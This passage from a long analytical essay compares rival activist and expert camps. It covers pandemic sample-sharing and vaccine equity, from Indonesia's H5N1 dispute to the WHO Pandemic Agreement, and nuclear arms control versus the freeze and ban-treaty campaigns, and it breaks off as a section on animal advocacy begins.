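Environmental organisations at the UN talks still have two coordinating networks, CAN and a successor to CJN called the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice, which share their allotted speaking time. This is coexistence on the four-state scale, with bridging on the fund. Southern campaigners now have some of the access they lacked in 2009. At the July board meeting, Aleijn Reintegrado of the Asian Peoples' Movement on Debt and Development, speaking for the environmental groups, told the board that rich countries were legally obliged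 to pay. The board then settled its fundraising strategy in consultations closed to observers. Developing countries hold 14 of the board's 26 seats, but this majority only lets them decide how to divide the money that other governments choose to give.

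## Threat or entitlement: health security and global health equity

In the argument over pandemics, developing countries had samples of dangerous viruses, which rich countries badly wanted because scientists use them to track outbreaks and make vaccines. This let them bargain, whereas they have little to offer in return for climate compensation. In 2011 they won a share of future flu vaccines in exchange for their samples. A deal like this gives each side something without requiring either to change its mind. It might end a rift, or it might only postpone the argument until the next disease.

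### Two kinds of global health

In 2010 the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff published "Two Regimes of Global Health", an essay about two enterprises that are both called "global health". People in global health security prepare for future outbreaks that could do catastrophic damage to rich countries. People in humanitarian biomedicine treat diseases that already kill many poor people, such as AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In *Further reflections on “Two Regimes of Global Health”*, a post for the journal *Humanity*, Lakoff added that people often blur the two because "global health" sounds virtuous and apolitical, which helps attract very different donors.

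Health security is mainly the work of government agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. They employ epidemiologists, virologists and emergency planners, some of them in the armed forces. The US Navy, for instance, ran a virus laboratory in Jakarta. Most of the money comes from national budgets, and warnings about pandemics reach the top of government. Humanitarian biomedicine depends more on philanthropists, activists who campaign for cheaper drugs, and charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières, whose doctors and nurses treat patients. As Lakoff points out, donors respond to acute emergencies, so charities struggle to keep treating chronic illness once attention moves elsewhere.

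So health security and global health equity differ in status, though some institutions work on both. The Gates Foundation, for example, pays for vaccines against common childhood diseases and has also commissioned research on the supply of pandemic flu vaccine.

The two also protect different people. Lakoff argues that under health security, alerts are global but the response stays national. If a village clinic in Cambodia reports a strange flu, the whole world benefits from the warning, but the antiviral drugs are in warehouses in Europe and North America. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018) makes a similar criticism, that "security" in this field usually means the security of states rather than of people.

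Some critics of health security want more than humanitarian help. They think poor countries are entitled to medicines, especially medicines that companies developed with those countries' own viruses. Supporting this claim is separate from treating patients, and a charity or government may do only one of the two.

### Indonesia stops sharing

For more than fifty years, national laboratories had sent flu samples free of charge to a WHO network. From 2004 the network's main concern was H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it. By the end of 2006 Indonesia had reported more human cases and deaths than any other country.

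*Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) traces the dispute partly to an earlier drug shortage. In 2005 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, tried to buy the antiviral Tamiflu for the country's first patients. By Supari's account, none was available because rich countries with no cases were stockpiling it. The next year a journalist told Supari that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Contrary to its own guidelines, WHO had passed such samples to companies without asking Indonesia, and the companies were offering the vaccines at prices Indonesia said it could not afford for its population of more than 220 million. In December 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples.

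Two months later WHO offered Supari a better laboratory and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She refused because she wanted Indonesia to receive vaccine as a right rather than as charity, saying "we own something precious to give". Her refusal suggests that the dispute was about more than Indonesia's own supply.

Supari had other motives too. Some Indonesian officials told a researcher that the minister was diverting attention from political failures, and others noted that defying the West was popular. Supari also accused the United States of using the samples to develop biological weapons, but there was no good evidence for this. According to *Viral sovereignty*, some people abroad in turn saw Indonesia's talk of sovereignty as illegitimate self-interest.

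Both sides also appealed to international law. In *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Fidler (2008) finds it plausible that Indonesia had no duty to share samples, since the network rested on custom and no treaty required sharing. Indonesia also relied on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over genetic resources in their territory. Fidler thinks this argument is weaker because nobody wanted to conserve H5N1, whereas the convention was meant to help countries conserve and profit from their biological resources.

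The United States relied on new international health rules that came into force in June 2007 and required governments to give WHO "public health information" about serious outbreaks. The Americans read this as including samples, but the rules did not mention them, so the text could support either side.

Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, accepted that poor countries had a legitimate concern about vaccines but objected to tying vaccines to samples. "World health should not be the subject of barter", he wrote in 2008. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of well over a hundred mostly developing countries, backed Indonesia that May.

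### The case for fear

Health-security specialists had good reasons to oppose Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples. If H5N1 began to spread easily between people, it might well do so first in Indonesia, and Indonesians might be among the first to die. Without samples, scientists could not anticipate that change or prepare an up-to-date vaccine. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, written during the dispute, called the refusal potentially dangerous for public health worldwide.

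Leavitt also feared that one successful demand would lead to endless others. That fear was reasonable, but it had not come true by 2010, when Elbe found that no other country had formally refused to share its viruses, even during the 2009 flu pandemic.

Fear of a pandemic also raised money. Elbe reports that governments and other donors pledged $2.7 billion to prepare for pandemic flu and had paid out $1.5 billion by 2008, and that more than 140 countries drew up plans. Experts had already warned that poor countries would have little access to a pandemic vaccine, but donors had given far less in response. In March 2007, after Indonesia had stopped sharing virus samples, the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries $18 million to help them make and store flu vaccine.

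But concern for the sick has sometimes raised more money than fear has. In 2003, after activists had campaigned for years for AIDS treatment, President George W. Bush promised $15 billion over five years to fight the disease abroad. Some of Bush's supporters also thought AIDS threatened the stability of states, but compassion was central to the case for the spending. The claim that fear raises more money therefore holds for pandemic flu, but not for global health as a whole.

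H5N1 had killed about 300 people worldwide by 2010, while tuberculosis was killing more than a million a year. But the money spent on flu was meant to prevent something much worse, so the comparison doesn't show that it was badly spent. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a flu pandemic that kills 50 million people. The expected toll is then 500,000 deaths a year, which would justify a large budget. But nobody can measure that chance with confidence, and people who think 1% is much too high will see the same budget as money diverted from people who are already sick.

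Equity advocates reply better when they accept the danger and ask who gets the protection. Elbe argues that fear helped cause the dispute through what scholars call securitization, in which officials present a problem as a threat to survival that justifies emergency measures. Governments rushed to buy drugs and vaccines, and poor countries saw that they would get them last. The same fear made Indonesia's viruses valuable enough to bargain with. Elbe acknowledges that Indonesian politics mattered too, and a single case can't show how much fear and politics each contributed.

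The 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic turned out to be fairly mild, and some European politicians accused WHO of exaggerating it. Lakoff thought that officials had little choice but to act prudently, and that a worse pandemic would have exposed a more serious failing, because the stockpiles and vaccine contracts covered only a small part of the world.

### The terms of the 2011 bargain

In May 2007 WHO's member states asked its director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and propose fairer rules. Indonesia sent some samples that September, but the talks went on for years. According to WHO, governments still disagreed in 2010 about whether sharing benefits should be mandatory or voluntary for companies. The director-general suggested a compromise in which every vaccine company in the system would have to contribute something but could choose what.

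Governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework on this basis in 2011. Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic with WHO's laboratories, and a company that wants the viruses signs a contract with WHO. Under WHO's standard contract, a maker of vaccines or antivirals must accept at least two of these six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced;
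- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments;
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties;
- license its technology without royalties.

The 10% is negotiable between 5% and 20%. A company that makes 200 million doses and accepts the first two commitments at 10% would donate 20 million doses and sell WHO up to 20 million more at a low price. Another company could reserve 20 million doses, license its technology for a royalty and donate nothing. Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, companies also pay WHO a yearly contribution towards flu preparedness in countries where it is weak.

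Rich countries got a reliable supply of samples, and poor countries got a contractual claim on vaccine while factories were still producing it, so they would not have to wait for every rich country to finish buying. Leavitt failed to keep samples and benefits separate. Supari also failed to establish that the country of origin owned the virus and its benefits, since the companies' promises are to WHO.

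In the interview *One world, one health*, the virologist Malik Peiris called the framework a start but said it had not totally solved the problem. Another interviewee, the infectious-disease researcher Peter Horby, said Indonesia's refusal had done some good by forcing people to think about sharing fairly. But the framework covers only influenza, and no flu pandemic had tested it when a coronavirus strained the whole system.

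### Covid-19

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Companies used it to design vaccines within days, and they owed nothing in return because the 2011 framework did not apply. No country could withhold the virus as Indonesia had withheld H5N1.

That year Gavi, which buys childhood vaccines for poor countries, created COVAX with WHO and CEPI, which funds vaccines against future epidemics. The programme brought humanitarian and security organisations together. They wanted countries to buy vaccine jointly, with each participating country getting enough for 20% of its people before any got more. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

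Rich governments signed their own Covid vaccine contracts early, often for far more doses than they had people. COVAX had less money at the start and relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 when its own cases soared. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022 and had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023, but most of the second billion came after the worst of the shortage.

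India and South Africa had proposed another remedy in October 2020, asking the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on Covid-19 products so that more factories could make them. More than a hundred countries supported the idea, and in May 2021 the United States backed a waiver for vaccines. The EU, Britain and Switzerland resisted. Opponents argued that a lack of know-how and raw materials limited production more than intellectual property rights did, and that a waiver would discourage investment in the next vaccine. Both points had force in the short run. But supporters could reply that nobody invests in a new factory while a patent holder can shut it down, and that an early waiver would have left time to build.

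In June 2022 governments settled on a narrower measure that made it easier for developing countries to produce and export Covid-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent. It left out tests and treatments and did not require companies to share know-how. Vaccines were no longer scarce by then, so the measure made little practical difference.

Openness could also hurt the countries that practised it. When scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments responded by banning travellers from the region. Lakoff's description from 2010 fitted this response well, because the alert was global but each country looked after itself.

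### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part. The agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, extends the flu bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, with at least half of that donated and the rest offered at affordable prices.

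Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and the agreement cannot take effect until they finish the annex. They missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

African governments and the EU have proposed rival systems. As Buder explains, both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, but they differ over who keeps the samples and sequences, on what terms others may use them, and when a user's obligations begin. Under the African "federated model", countries or regions would keep control of the material, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access.

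The rule matters most for sequences, because a company that can download one from an open database doesn't need to sign anything. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, argued that governments would share faster and with more confidence if they could trace how others used their data and see what they received in return. Supporters of open databases worry that controls would slow research when speed matters most.

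Countries also disagree about timing. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in talks in September, many countries wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. But some rich countries that wanted early access were unwilling to promise vaccines and drugs before an outbreak became a pandemic. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, a campaign group, and relies largely on unnamed delegates, but the gap in the proposal is easy to see. If a new virus killed 2,000 people in one country before doctors contained it, that country would have shared its samples at once and received nothing, although its openness may have prevented a pandemic.

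Developing countries differ in bargaining power. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* observes that Brazil and Namibia both have national laws on sharing benefits, but Brazil's investment in making medicines gives it more leverage. A country must have factories to make use of a licence, so those without them mostly need doses.

The Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex was still unfinished after the November 2026 meeting. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target date.

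### Whether the exchange closed the rift

The 2011 exchange seems to have settled the dispute over flu samples reasonably well. It gave both sides a reason to stay in the same system. Until the September talks, the draft annex included a note about excluding influenza, presumably because the older framework already covers it. On the four-state scale, governments moved from confrontation to bridging, at least on influenza.

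The bargain did not extend to other diseases, partly because it depended on temporary leverage. Indonesia had that leverage because rich countries were afraid of H5N1 and needed the physical virus. Once companies could work from a published sequence, poor countries had less to trade, and after Covid-19 they had less reason to trust promises about the next emergency. The two sides had also never agreed on the principle. A rich government can see the 10% as something it gives in exchange for samples, while a poor one sees it as part of what it is owed. Both can sign the same contract, but they have to argue again when it doesn't cover a new case.

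The exchange therefore settled one dispute and suspended the wider rift. A finished annex would probably do the same until a pandemic showed whether companies delivered the doses and governments allowed their export. Indonesia's position has changed little since. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Indonesia's delegate, speaking for a group of countries, told the negotiators that none of them wanted to "depend on charity" in the next pandemic.

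## Expert authority: arms-control specialists and anti-nuclear activists

Unlike Indonesia, which had viruses to bargain with, opponents of nuclear weapons have rarely had anything their governments needed. They have also faced specialists who could tell them they did not understand the subject. Both groups want to prevent nuclear war, but the specialists know the weapons, the treaties and often the officials, which has given them a standing that activists could not easily match by gathering supporters.

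### Stability or abolition

Arms control starts from deterrence, the idea that a country will not attack if it expects devastating retaliation. Arms-control specialists try to keep deterrence stable, meaning that neither side would gain by striking first. They rely on arms limits that each side can verify. Disarmament activists reject reliance on nuclear weapons altogether.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles with 20 of its own and keep 80. If every missile carries only one, the attacker can fire all 100 and destroy just 50, leaving itself with none and its victim with 50. A specialist would therefore welcome a treaty against many-warhead missiles even if each side still had 100 missiles. An activist would object that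 either attack involves at least 100 nuclear explosions, and that the specialist is counting surviving missiles rather than surviving people.

The main disagreement is over how long deterrence can keep working. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of a war within 50 years is about 39%. If it is 0.1% a year, the 50-year chance is about 5%. Activists think that any such risk, run for long enough, ends in disaster. Xolisa Mabhongo, a South African diplomat, said in 2026 that the idea of keeping the weapons for ever without using them "defies credibility" (allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026)). Specialists can reply that the yearly risk is not fixed. Good arms limits may lower it now, while disarmament that one country could secretly reverse might raise it. Many specialists also want abolition eventually, so they disagree with activists partly about which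 steps should come first and how fast to take them.

### A proposal that voters could understand

Randall Forsberg learned about arms control among specialists. She started as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where she discovered that talks on a complete test ban had failed in 1963 because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. She wondered why nobody had settled on five. By 1979 she was studying for a doctorate in military policy and arms control at MIT.

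The main peace groups were then asking the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. They had also disagreed about SALT II, a 1979 treaty that limited some weapons but permitted new ones. According to Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told a meeting of activists that December that "the great majority of the American people" would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop.

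Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft to carry them. Cuts could follow. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, she explained that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. A voter could have an opinion on whether to stop the arms race without knowing how SALT II classified launchers.

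The organisers also took care to look respectable. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis. The first coordinator, Randy Kehler, had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, but Wittner describes him as clean-cut and anxious to stay in the mainstream.

Support grew quickly. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on the freeze approved it, and in March 1982, so did 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York for a freeze and for more spending on human needs. That autumn about a third of the US electorate could vote on the freeze. Voters approved it in nine of the ten states and 34 of the 37 cities and counties where it was on the ballot. In 1983 polls, an average of 72% were in favour and 20% against.

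### The objections

President Ronald Reagan objected to a freeze mainly on bargaining grounds. Illinois Issues (1983) summarised his administration's view that the Soviet Union was ahead and would reduce its forces only if it faced an American build-up. The dispute was sharpest over Europe, where the Soviets had deployed new medium-range missiles and the United States planned to answer with its own. A freeze in 1982 would have stopped the American missiles and left the Soviet ones in place. Forsberg's supporters thought the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, and that an American build-up was more likely to provoke a Soviet one than a concession.

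Critics also doubted that anyone could verify a freeze. Satellites could be used to count silos and monitor missile tests, but not to count the warheads being made inside a factory. Supporters replied that a complete freeze would be easier to check than a numerical limit, because a photograph of one new missile would prove a violation, while a limit of 1,000 missiles would require counting all of them. This was a good argument for missiles and large tests, but a much weaker one for warheads, which are small and easy to hide.

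The specialists also objected that a freeze would preserve weapons they considered destabilizing as well as block new ones. The largest Soviet missiles carried ten warheads each, and some specialists wanted both countries to replace such missiles with single-warhead ones, which a complete ban on production would forbid.

Other specialists thought this got the priorities wrong, because most of the weapons about to enter service would make a first strike more tempting. In *The Nuclear Freeze*, published in a physics magazine, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel (1983) argued that deployment of such weapons "must stop now". They cited an official American report warning that the Soviets might respond by preparing to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead had landed. If they did, a false alarm could start a war.

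The technical arguments did not all favour one side, and many of the people making them also had political reasons. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the freeze "a false answer". Reagan had opposed every arms-control agreement that earlier presidents negotiated, so specialists who believed in treaties had lost influence in Washington and had some reason to welcome a mass movement.

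The administration also attacked the campaign's legitimacy. Reagan said in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped instigate it. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial that year dismissed the campaign as "hysteria".

### What the House of Representatives passed

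In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield proposed in Congress an immediate nuclear freeze. The Congressional Research Service (1982) compared their proposal with a rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, who wanted a freeze only at equal and much lower levels. The word "freeze" had become so popular that opponents used it for a plan that allowed the United States to build more weapons first.

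The House nearly adopted the original idea in 1982 and debated it again the next spring. The vote counts below come from Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* and *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, and from two newspaper reports of the time, *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
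| August 1982 | Replace the freeze with a call for reductions | 204 | 202 |
| March 1983 | Let Reagan negotiate either a freeze or his own reductions | 209 | 215 |
| May 1983 | Tie the freeze to reductions within a set time | 221 | 203 |
| 4 May 1983 | Pass the amended freeze resolution | 278 | 149 |

The amendment that passed in May 1983 made the freeze depend on cuts. If negotiators gave themselves two years to achieve cuts and failed, the freeze would end and both countries could build again. Forsberg had wanted the freeze to come first and to last whether or not anyone agreed on cuts.

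The final text contained other concessions. Until both countries ratified an agreement, the resolution would not prevent the United States from modernising its weapons. This was a smaller concession than it seemed, because a two-sided freeze would not have bound the Americans before the Soviets agreed. A more important concession allowed old weapons to be replaced one for one with others of the same type. If factories could keep making replacements, a new missile would no longer prove a violation, and the freeze would lose much of its advantage in verification.

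Both sides claimed victory. The resolution was non-binding, and the Republican-led Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election easily. Press coverage declined after 1983, and the movement dwindled. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older group to form what became Peace Action.

### Whether protest or expertise changed policy

Wittner thinks the campaign succeeded despite this. In April 1982, about a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, recalled leading a group drawn from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to oppose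 the freeze, which suggests that the administration took the movement seriously.

The political scientist David Meyer gave a less flattering account in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), in which the freeze grew out of a quarrel among elites. In his account, Reagan shut supporters of arms control out of government, some of them took their case to the public, and politicians then turned the public's demand back into ordinary arms control. The amended House resolution fits this account well, as does the Congressional Research Service's observation that the administration's delay in announcing its own proposal left "a void" for the freeze to fill.

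Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) compares several waves of protest and concludes that activists could push American governments towards negotiation by threatening their electoral prospects, strengthening sympathetic members of Congress, or giving arguments to officials who already wanted talks. On this account, protest works partly through insiders, so it makes little sense to credit only the activists or only the insiders.

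The evidence is strongest for Reagan's change of language and for the opening of talks on long-range weapons in June 1982. It is weaker for the later treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range ones in 1991. By then the American movement was much smaller. Wittner points out that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met Western campaigners and credited their influence. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue, and Reagan's supporters can argue that the American missiles in Europe gave Moscow a reason to bargain. At a Wilson Center discussion, a retired arms-control negotiator and a diplomatic historian broadly accepted Wittner's thesis but disagreed on important points.

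Both treaties set numbers and provided for inspections, as specialists had wanted, but neither was a freeze. Protest probably did more than expertise to make the American government negotiate, but less to determine what it could sign. The activists' larger demands may also have made ordinary treaties look moderate.

Some people combined expertise with activism. Von Hippel helped arrange for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to install earthquake monitors near the main Soviet test site in 1986, which showed that the Soviet government might accept inspection. Forsberg founded her own research institute, and President George H. W. Bush's administration later consulted her on nuclear policy. Her career suggests that an activist could get specialists to listen, but she had studied arms control at MIT and could discuss it in their terms.

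### Who was heard

Carol Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, described how much that language mattered. In the summer of 1984 Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a workshop on nuclear strategy and arms control. The instructors, nearly all men, were what Cohn calls defence intellectuals, civilian experts who moved between government, universities and think tanks. Cohn then spent a year at a university centre that studied the subject, attending lectures, talking to analysts and interviewing graduate students.

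The experts used bland words for terrible events, calling dead civilians "collateral damage" and an attack on cities a "countervalue" attack. Cohn kept speaking plain English to see whether a well-informed person could hold a serious conversation that way. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however complex her questions were. When she gave up and began to use phrases such as "escalation dominance", they answered her at length.

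The vocabulary also limited what Cohn could say. The nearest equivalent of "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to the balance of weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a "soft-headed activist" rather than an expert. Cohn traced this to the theory's subject, which was weapons rather than people. In one published argument for single-warhead missiles, similar to the example of the 100 silos, the attacker in a nuclear war "ends up worse off" than its victim, which is true only if you count missiles and ignore the dead.

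Once she had learned the language, Cohn found that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She concluded that officials would ignore activists who refused to learn it, but that activists who did learn it might start to think like the people they opposed.

Status made the language more attractive. The workshop paid its participants a large fee and put them up in luxury. Lecturers mentioned what they had told President Kennedy, and participants could sit next to prominent politicians at lunch. Technical expertise was therefore a source of status, because it brought money, company and access to power. It also protected the experts from criticism, because they could grant that a moral question was important and still say it was outside their profession.

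Cohn's evidence is limited. She observed one centre for about a year, chose which conversations to report, and already considered nuclear strategy destructive. She did not compare her experience with that of a male newcomer who also spoke plain English, so we can't tell how far the men were reacting to her sex, her vocabulary or her inexperience. She noted that women and men both enjoyed using the jargon, as did opponents of the arms race. Much of the article concerns sexual imagery, such as talk of "patting" missiles, but Cohn warned against inferring an individual's motives from it.

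She also suspected that the official language mostly justified decisions governments had made for other reasons. If so, activists who were excluded from it lost public respect more than real influence over weapons. The freeze campaign supports this in part, since it reached Congress through voters who had never learned the language.

The specialists did not ignore Cohn entirely, either. A version of her study came out of a conference hosted in August 1987 by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, according to the institute (IGCC 2025). The institute's founder, Herbert York, had been the first director of a nuclear weapons laboratory and later negotiated for a test ban. Cohn's article is still in use, and Paul Musgrave's *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran* began as notes for a university course on nuclear weapons.

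### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The freeze had needed Washington and Moscow to agree. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, sought a treaty that could succeed without them. It grew out of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors, and drew on earlier campaigns that had won bans on landmines and cluster bombs even though several major military powers did not join.

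ICAN and sympathetic governments changed the subject from the balance of weapons to what a nuclear explosion does to people. At three intergovernmental conferences in 2013 and 2014, speakers described burns, fallout, famine and how hospitals would be unable to cope. Doctors, relief workers and survivors were the experts on these questions, so strategists could no longer dismiss everyone else as amateurs. This boundary work favoured the activists because it widened the range of knowledge that counted as expertise.

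The campaign also moved its effort from the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to the UN General Assembly. Under the NPT, the main existing agreement, dating from 1968, five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The review conferences work by consensus, so a single government can block the result. The General Assembly can act by majority, and in December 2016 it voted to open talks on a ban.

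Governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017. It forbids members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Akira Kawasaki, 2026) reports 122 votes in favour. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, while the nuclear powers and almost all their allies stayed away. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty took effect in January 2021.

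By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have NATO's members, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection (Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026)). The division here partly follows nationality, since most of the parties are in Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia and the Pacific, though Austria and Ireland were among the treaty's leading sponsors.

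### Arguments over the ban

The plainest criticism of the treaty is that it has not eliminated any warheads. Libby Flatoff spoke for the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes negotiated limits, at the treaty's first review conference, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026. In its statement, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the group credits the treaty with strengthening norms against nuclear threats, use and testing. But it also says the treaty has not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers, and asks campaigners to "recalibrate" towards concrete steps.

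Campaigners reply that a ban works slowly, by making the weapons disreputable. Melissa Parke, ICAN's director, claimed some early influence. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports her noting that Britain had opened an inquiry into its nuclear-test veterans the week before and that France had just extended its compensation law for test victims. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and victims had pressed both governments for years. Both concessions also concerned past tests, and neither country gave up any weapons.

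Critics also argue that the campaign puts more pressure on democracies. Campaigners can lobby the Dutch parliament to send home the American bombs that the Netherlands hosts, but they cannot lobby freely in Moscow or Pyongyang. If only democracies responded to the ban, it might weaken one side's deterrent and leave the other's intact. ICAN treats all nine arsenals as illegitimate, which is consistent, but governments still differ in how they respond to protest. This seems the hardest objection to answer, at least for people who think deterrence works.

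Specialists also find the treaty's verification provisions too weak. The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), says that the parties "shall designate a competent international authority" to check that a country has eliminated its programme, but they have not yet chosen one. Supporters can answer that nobody can design inspections of British or Pakistani warheads without help from Britain or Pakistan, and Kawasaki reports that the parties are discussing how to do it. One of the first co-chairs of the treaty's scientific advisory group was Zia Mian, a physicist from the Princeton programme that Feiveson and von Hippel founded. The delay is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest technical work until a nuclear power decides to join.

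The record gives little support to some critics' fear that a second treaty would undermine the NPT. The 2015 NPT review conference failed before the ban treaty existed, over a proposed zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over language about a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Campaigners blame the nuclear powers for breaking their promise to disarm. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025) rejects "complex international security environments" as an excuse for this.

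### After New START

By the end of 2026, specialists had less to show for their own approach. New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February, leaving the two countries' long-range arsenals without a binding limit for the first time since 1972. On 22 May the NPT review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had put forward four drafts (United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026)). He called the result "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

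The ban treaty's supporters had a small influence on that conference. IPS (2026) reports that the final draft made few references to the ban, but for the first time mentioned the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing. The parties to the ban reached agreement more easily at their own conference, where they adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus on 4 December (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)). They agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by testing with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund. Agreement is easier when every government that would have to give up weapons is absent, although 46 countries outside the treaty attended as observers.

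People with recognised expertise now routinely speak on the activists' side. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and co-president of IPPNW (2026), addressed the conference as a physician. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima at 13, spoke for affected communities. Their authority comes from medicine and experience, and it has given them little access to the officials who plan nuclear forces.

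On the four-state scale, the relationship between arms-control advocates and abolitionists is coexistence, with some bridging. They attend the same meetings and share some demands, including human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association even accepts that the assumptions behind nuclear deterrence are "misguided". But the association is at the dovish end of its profession, and specialists who defend deterrence, many of them in government, are much further from the activists.

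The groups' current demands still reflect the old disagreement. The declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and urges every country to join the treaty, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026). Parke told the conference that there is no such thing as "responsible management of a genocidal capability". The Arms Control Association wants Washington and Moscow to resume talks on a successor to New START, and the major nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces in the meantime.

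## Reform or abolition: the dispute within animal advocacy

Some animal advocates think that reforms in their own field do harm. Few opponents of nuclear weapons thought this about cutting warheads, though they often found arms-control treaties too weak. Welfare reformers want people to cause animals less suffering, for example by giving hens more space. Abolitionists hold that using animals is wrong in itself, however kindly people treat them, and many believe that successful reforms make animal use last longer.

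Many reformers also hope that animal farming will end one day. They disagree with abolitionists mainly about whether better cages bring that end closer or delay it.

### Three views of what people owe animals

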